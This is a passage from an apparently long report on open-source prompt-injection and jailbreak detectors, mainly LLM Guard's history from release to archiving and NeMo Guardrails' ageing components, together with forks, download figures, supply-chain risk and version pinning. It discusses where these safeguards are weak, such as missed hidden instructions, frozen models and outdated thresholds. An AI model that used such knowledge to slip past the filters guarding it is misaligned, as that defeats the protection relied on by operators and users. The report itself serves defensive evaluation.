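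In one case, a user asked about a speeding record in Nanjing, and the agent made a correct call that deserved a 2, the top score. FlowJudge gave it scores of 1, 2 and 1. According to the first explanation, the call met all three conditions but lost a point for a missing detail. According to the second, the output was missing the list of tools, but the call still received full marks. A developer who read only one of these explanations might well have found it convincing.

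Mozilla.ai stresses that neither judge was built for this task, so the results don't show how well the judges do the work they were trained for. Its catalogue now includes a judge model that covers function calls. Ordinary code can check whether the function is on the list and whether the required parameters are present, so a judge is needed only to assess whether the call suits the user's request.

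## What happens to a packaged detector after its release?

A test score describes a detector at the time of the test, but applications can run the same detector for years afterwards. It can become outdated in three ways: the code can stop installing on current software, attacks and language models can change while the detector stays the same, and researchers can find better methods that the package doesn't adopt. LLM Guard, which its owner no longer maintains, has become outdated in all three ways. NeMo Guardrails is still under development, but some of its parts have become outdated too.

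### LLM Guard from 2023 to 2026

LLM Guard's first release came out on 7 August 2023. Yaremchuk, one of its makers, told Help Net Security that they wanted it to become "the market's preferred open-source security toolkit". They published 17 releases before the end of that year. Protect AI's changelog also shows how often the detector behind the prompt-injection scanner changed:

| Date | Change | Stated reason |
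|---|---|---|
| 21 September 2023 | Classifier from the developer JasperLS | Fewer false positives |
| 7 October 2023 | Second scanner, using a model from the GPTFuzz research project | None |
| 9 November 2023 | One scanner with a choice of models, including deepset's classifier | None |
| 25 November 2023 | The makers' own first model | None |
| 23 April 2024 | Protect AI's second model | Better accuracy |

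Developers who kept updating probably benefited, because Protect AI's second model raised less than half as many false alarms on NotInject as deepset's classifier.

Development then slowed, with seven releases in 2024 and one in 2025. In February 2025, RepositoryStats' *protectai / llm-guard* showed that nobody had changed the code for three months. Palo Alto Networks (2025), a large security company, announced on 28 April that it would buy Protect AI. LLM Guard's last release, 0.3.16, followed on 19 May. Among other things, it fixed two scanners that removed only the first occurrence of a forbidden text.

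Palo Alto Networks completed its purchase of Protect AI on 22 July 2025 and said that the acquired technology and team would become part of Prisma AIRS, its commercial AI security platform. It did not mention LLM Guard in that announcement. In October, the company launched a new version of Prisma AIRS and declared the integration complete.

Ben reports in *LLM Guard Is Archived* that the repository was archived on 9 July 2026, which made it read-only. Ben works for Grepture, which sells a competing product, but Cankurt also reports the archiving and adds that Protect AI says it no longer maintains the project or its models on Hugging Face. Protect AI's model card for the second injection model had no such notice in early June, which is consistent with a decision in July.

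The package's slowdown began before the purchase that Ben blames for its decline. Eight months had already passed without a release when Palo Alto Networks announced its plans. The purchase may still have determined what finally happened to the package.

### Downloads of an unmaintained detector

People and automated systems kept downloading LLM Guard. In June 2026, pepy.tech counted 266,751 downloads in 30 days, about three times the package's monthly average since launch. These downloads did not all come from separate users, because such counts may include automated builds and mirrors (servers that copy the whole package index), according to PyPI Stats' *Blog*.

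Older publicity is even less reliable. In January 2024, Protect AI claimed over 2.5 million downloads a month for the package, but pepy.tech's lifetime total was only about 3 million by June 2026. The earlier figure may have included downloads of the models.

Some applications use an even older detector than the last release uses. Mixpeek's *deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection* listed about 90,000 monthly downloads for Protect AI's first injection model in April 2026, although that model's card directs users to the second. The second model had 19,850 downloads in the month before early June. One likely explanation is that developers wrote the first model's name into their code and never changed it.

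The detector also spreads through copies. HikmaAI's *INT8 ONNX export of protectai/deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* (2026) is a version of the second model compressed to about half its original size without retraining. astoreyai trained the same model further on 546 texts, which took 56 seconds. Someone who downloads one of these copies may never see a warning on the original page. Geada's tutorial for Red Hat used a Protect AI classifier in September 2026, two months after the archiving.

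An archived package still works, and archiving LLM Guard did not change its verdicts. But its users can no longer expect Protect AI to fix bugs, add patterns for new kinds of access key or respond to vulnerabilities in the libraries it depends on. Ben advises them to list the scanners they run before looking for a replacement. In his experience, these are usually the ones for personal data, secrets and prompt injection, and sometimes toxicity.

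Automated ratings may not alert a developer to the problem. In April 2026, before the project was archived, DepScope, a site that scores software packages, called LLM Guard "safe to use" and gave it full marks for security because the site had no record of vulnerabilities in it. The score does not measure how many attacks the scanners catch. beam's *protectai/llm-guard* still rated the project "stable" in October.

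### When the code stops installing

A Python package declares which versions of Python and other libraries it accepts. LLM Guard's last release accepts Python 3.10 to 3.12, according to Cankurt, so it doesn't install normally on 3.13 or later. In mid-2024 the package also had an upper limit on PyTorch, the library that runs its models. Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / protectai/llm-guard issues and pull requests* lists an automated request to raise that limit from version 2.3.0 to 2.3.1.

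Much of the work of keeping a package usable is small changes like these. Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / protectai / llm-guard issue stats* shows that bots had submitted 118 of the project's 140 proposed code changes by then. A bot can propose a new version number, but a maintainer has to accept it and publish a release. Without a new release, developers eventually have to keep the rest of their application on old versions, repair the package themselves or run it on a separate server.

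Another developer has started a fork, a separately maintained copy of the code. According to PyPI's *LLM Guard Rails*, version 0.3.18 of the fork supports Python 3.10 to 3.14 and fixes vulnerabilities in two libraries, including the part of Presidio that masks personal data. It also fixes several reported bugs, including one in the prompt-injection scanner, and adds a scanner with more than ten patterns for threats to AI agents. The maintainer lists no retrained injection model, so users can run current software but probably get about the same recall and false positive rate as before.

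A second fork has attracted little use. DepScope's *akto-llm-guard* recorded 125 weekly downloads in May 2026, compared with 67,906 for the original in April.

NeMo Guardrails has a similar problem even though NVIDIA maintains it. beam's *Is NVIDIA-NeMo/Guardrails still actively maintained?* (2026) counted 116 contributors and dated the latest code change to 15 May 2026. But NVIDIA's documentation from June specified PyTorch 2.0.1, released in May 2023, for source installations of AlignScore, the package's trained grounding detector. The installation doesn't support Python 3.11, which came out in 2022, and PyTorch 2.0.1 is older than Python 3.12. The newest practical choice is therefore Python 3.10, whose security updates were due to end in October 2026.

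NVIDIA instead recommends running AlignScore in a Docker container with the old library versions it needs. The application sends texts to the container over the network, so the application itself can use current software. Somebody still has to monitor the old libraries in the container for vulnerabilities.

### When attacks and models change

When Protect AI released its second injection model in April 2024, it called the security of language models "a moving target" and said it could update such models often, potentially every week, because they were cheap to train. In January 2025, a Hugging Face listing still showed the model as last updated on 28 May 2024, and no later release of LLM Guard switched to another injection model.

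Ben argues that a frozen detector loses accuracy because attackers keep inventing new methods. This is plausible, but Ben gives no measurements for LLM Guard. BIPIA appeared in December 2023, before the model did, so the model's poor results on BIPIA's hidden instructions show a weakness it had from the start, not ageing. Researchers could test for ageing by collecting new attacks each year, running the same classifier on them at the same threshold and checking whether recall falls. Each year's attacks would have to be similar in type and difficulty, because differences in either could also change recall.

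In Geada's small trial, the Protect AI classifier still misjudged only one of his prompts, which suggests that a classifier's age matters less when attacks are obvious.

A detector can also become less useful because the language model it protects improves. If a company switches to a model that resists the gibberish suffixes used in 2023 attacks, NVIDIA's suffix rule prevents less harm but still raises the same false alarms.

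Harmless text changes as well. NVIDIA's perplexity rules still used gpt2-large in June 2026, and OpenAI trained that model before the term "COVID-19" existed. It can assign newer words a lower probability than a recent model would, which raises the perplexity score. A few such words should make little difference in a long message, but an ending full of new product names could score much too high.

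### When research moves on

Developers often add a new method to a package without removing the old one. NVIDIA added its random forest for detecting jailbreaks but kept the perplexity rules. It also kept AlignScore after newer grounding detectors had outperformed it.

Replacing an old part can take more work than it seems. NVIDIA's two perplexity thresholds, for example, are meaningful only for scores from gpt2-large. If NVIDIA switched to a newer model, it would have to score its jailbreaks and harmless texts again and choose new thresholds. Developers who had set their own thresholds would have to do the same. Keeping the old model avoids this work and leaves the behavior of existing applications unchanged.

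Meta replaced a detector after new research when it released Prompt Guard 2, and Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* tells developers to move to the new version. Developers have to make the switch themselves, and it can require new code. Meta dropped the injection label, so an application that acts only on that label would never react to the new detector's output.

LLM Guard did not adopt the method that Li and Liu published in 2024 to reduce over-defence, and its changelog records no new injection model after that. LLM Guard lets developers choose their own models, so some could perhaps have installed Li and Liu's detector, PIGuard, themselves. This would have added another risk, because the application must download and run program code that comes with PIGuard.

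Protect AI took one idea from research in April 2024, when it added NoRefusalLight. This scanner recognises a model's refusals by looking for common phrases, which the changelog attributes to "research papers". Researchers used such simple phrase lists too, so the package may have lost little of the original method.

### Do users' reports change a detector?

Users influenced LLM Guard, although Protect AI decided which requests to follow. The company says that people sent it questions and feedback on Slack every day, and that their reports helped it find weaknesses in its first injection model. It corrected some of these weaknesses in the second model and others by adding scanners.

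Measured accuracy on new datasets improved by less than half a percentage point. Feedback may have helped more on particular kinds of prompt, but Protect AI didn't publish results that would show this.

In September 2023 the makers removed a separate jailbreak scanner because it did the same job as the injection scanner. Protect AI later took most jailbreaks out of the injection model's training data, against users' wishes. It promised at the time to share news about a separate classifier, but no such classifier appears in the changelog.

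In mid-2024, one user asked for Python 3.12 support, which Protect AI added in June. Another asked for injection detection in German, but two years later the model still didn't handle languages other than English, according to its model card. The Python request was easier to act on because supporting a new version mainly requires changes to code and tests, while a German detector needs German attacks, German harmless prompts and another round of training.

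Protect AI also had a commercial reason to keep later improvements private. When it released the second model, it announced that further models with higher accuracy and support for longer texts would go only to its commercial partners. Reports from users of the free package may have helped improve those models, but those users would have had to pay to use them.

### The case for leaving a detector alone

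An unchanged detector is easier to audit. Suppose the online shop's auditors approve a classifier after it wrongly flags 5 of 1,000 harmless messages. If the model and its settings stay the same, rerunning those messages a year later should produce the same five false alarms. After an update, the auditors have to measure the error rate again. Even a release with no new model can affect the results. LLM Guard 0.3.16, for example, changed how the package calculates risk scores.

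In April 2024, Protect AI tied each model in LLM Guard to a fixed revision. Before that, whoever controlled a model's page on Hugging Face, in several cases an outside developer, could change the scanner's results by uploading new weights, without a new release of LLM Guard.

Updates can also be dangerous. PyPI's *Incident report LiteLLM Telnyx supply chain attack* (2026) describes a malicious release of LiteLLM, the widely used model gateway. The release, which the PyPI Stats blog called a "credential-stealing backdoor", was online for 2 hours and 32 minutes. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of installations at the time fetched the latest version automatically. At the usual rate of about 1,700 installations a minute, that would be roughly 100,000 to 130,000. Developers who had pinned an earlier version, telling the installer to use exactly that one, did not receive the malicious code.

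Pinning a detector keeps it the same, but its error rates can still shift if customers or attackers change what they write. Pinning also has to cover the libraries a package needs. DepScope lists 28 dependencies for LLM Guard, and a developer who pins only LLM Guard could still receive a harmful update to one of them.

A developer can get most of the benefits of both approaches by pinning a version and testing each new one before switching. The test should include the old labelled messages, recent harmless ones and newly published attacks. If the new version catches more attacks without too many extra false alarms, the developer can adopt it and set a new threshold. Users of LLM Guard can run the same test, but Protect AI has no newer free version of the injection model if the old one does badly.
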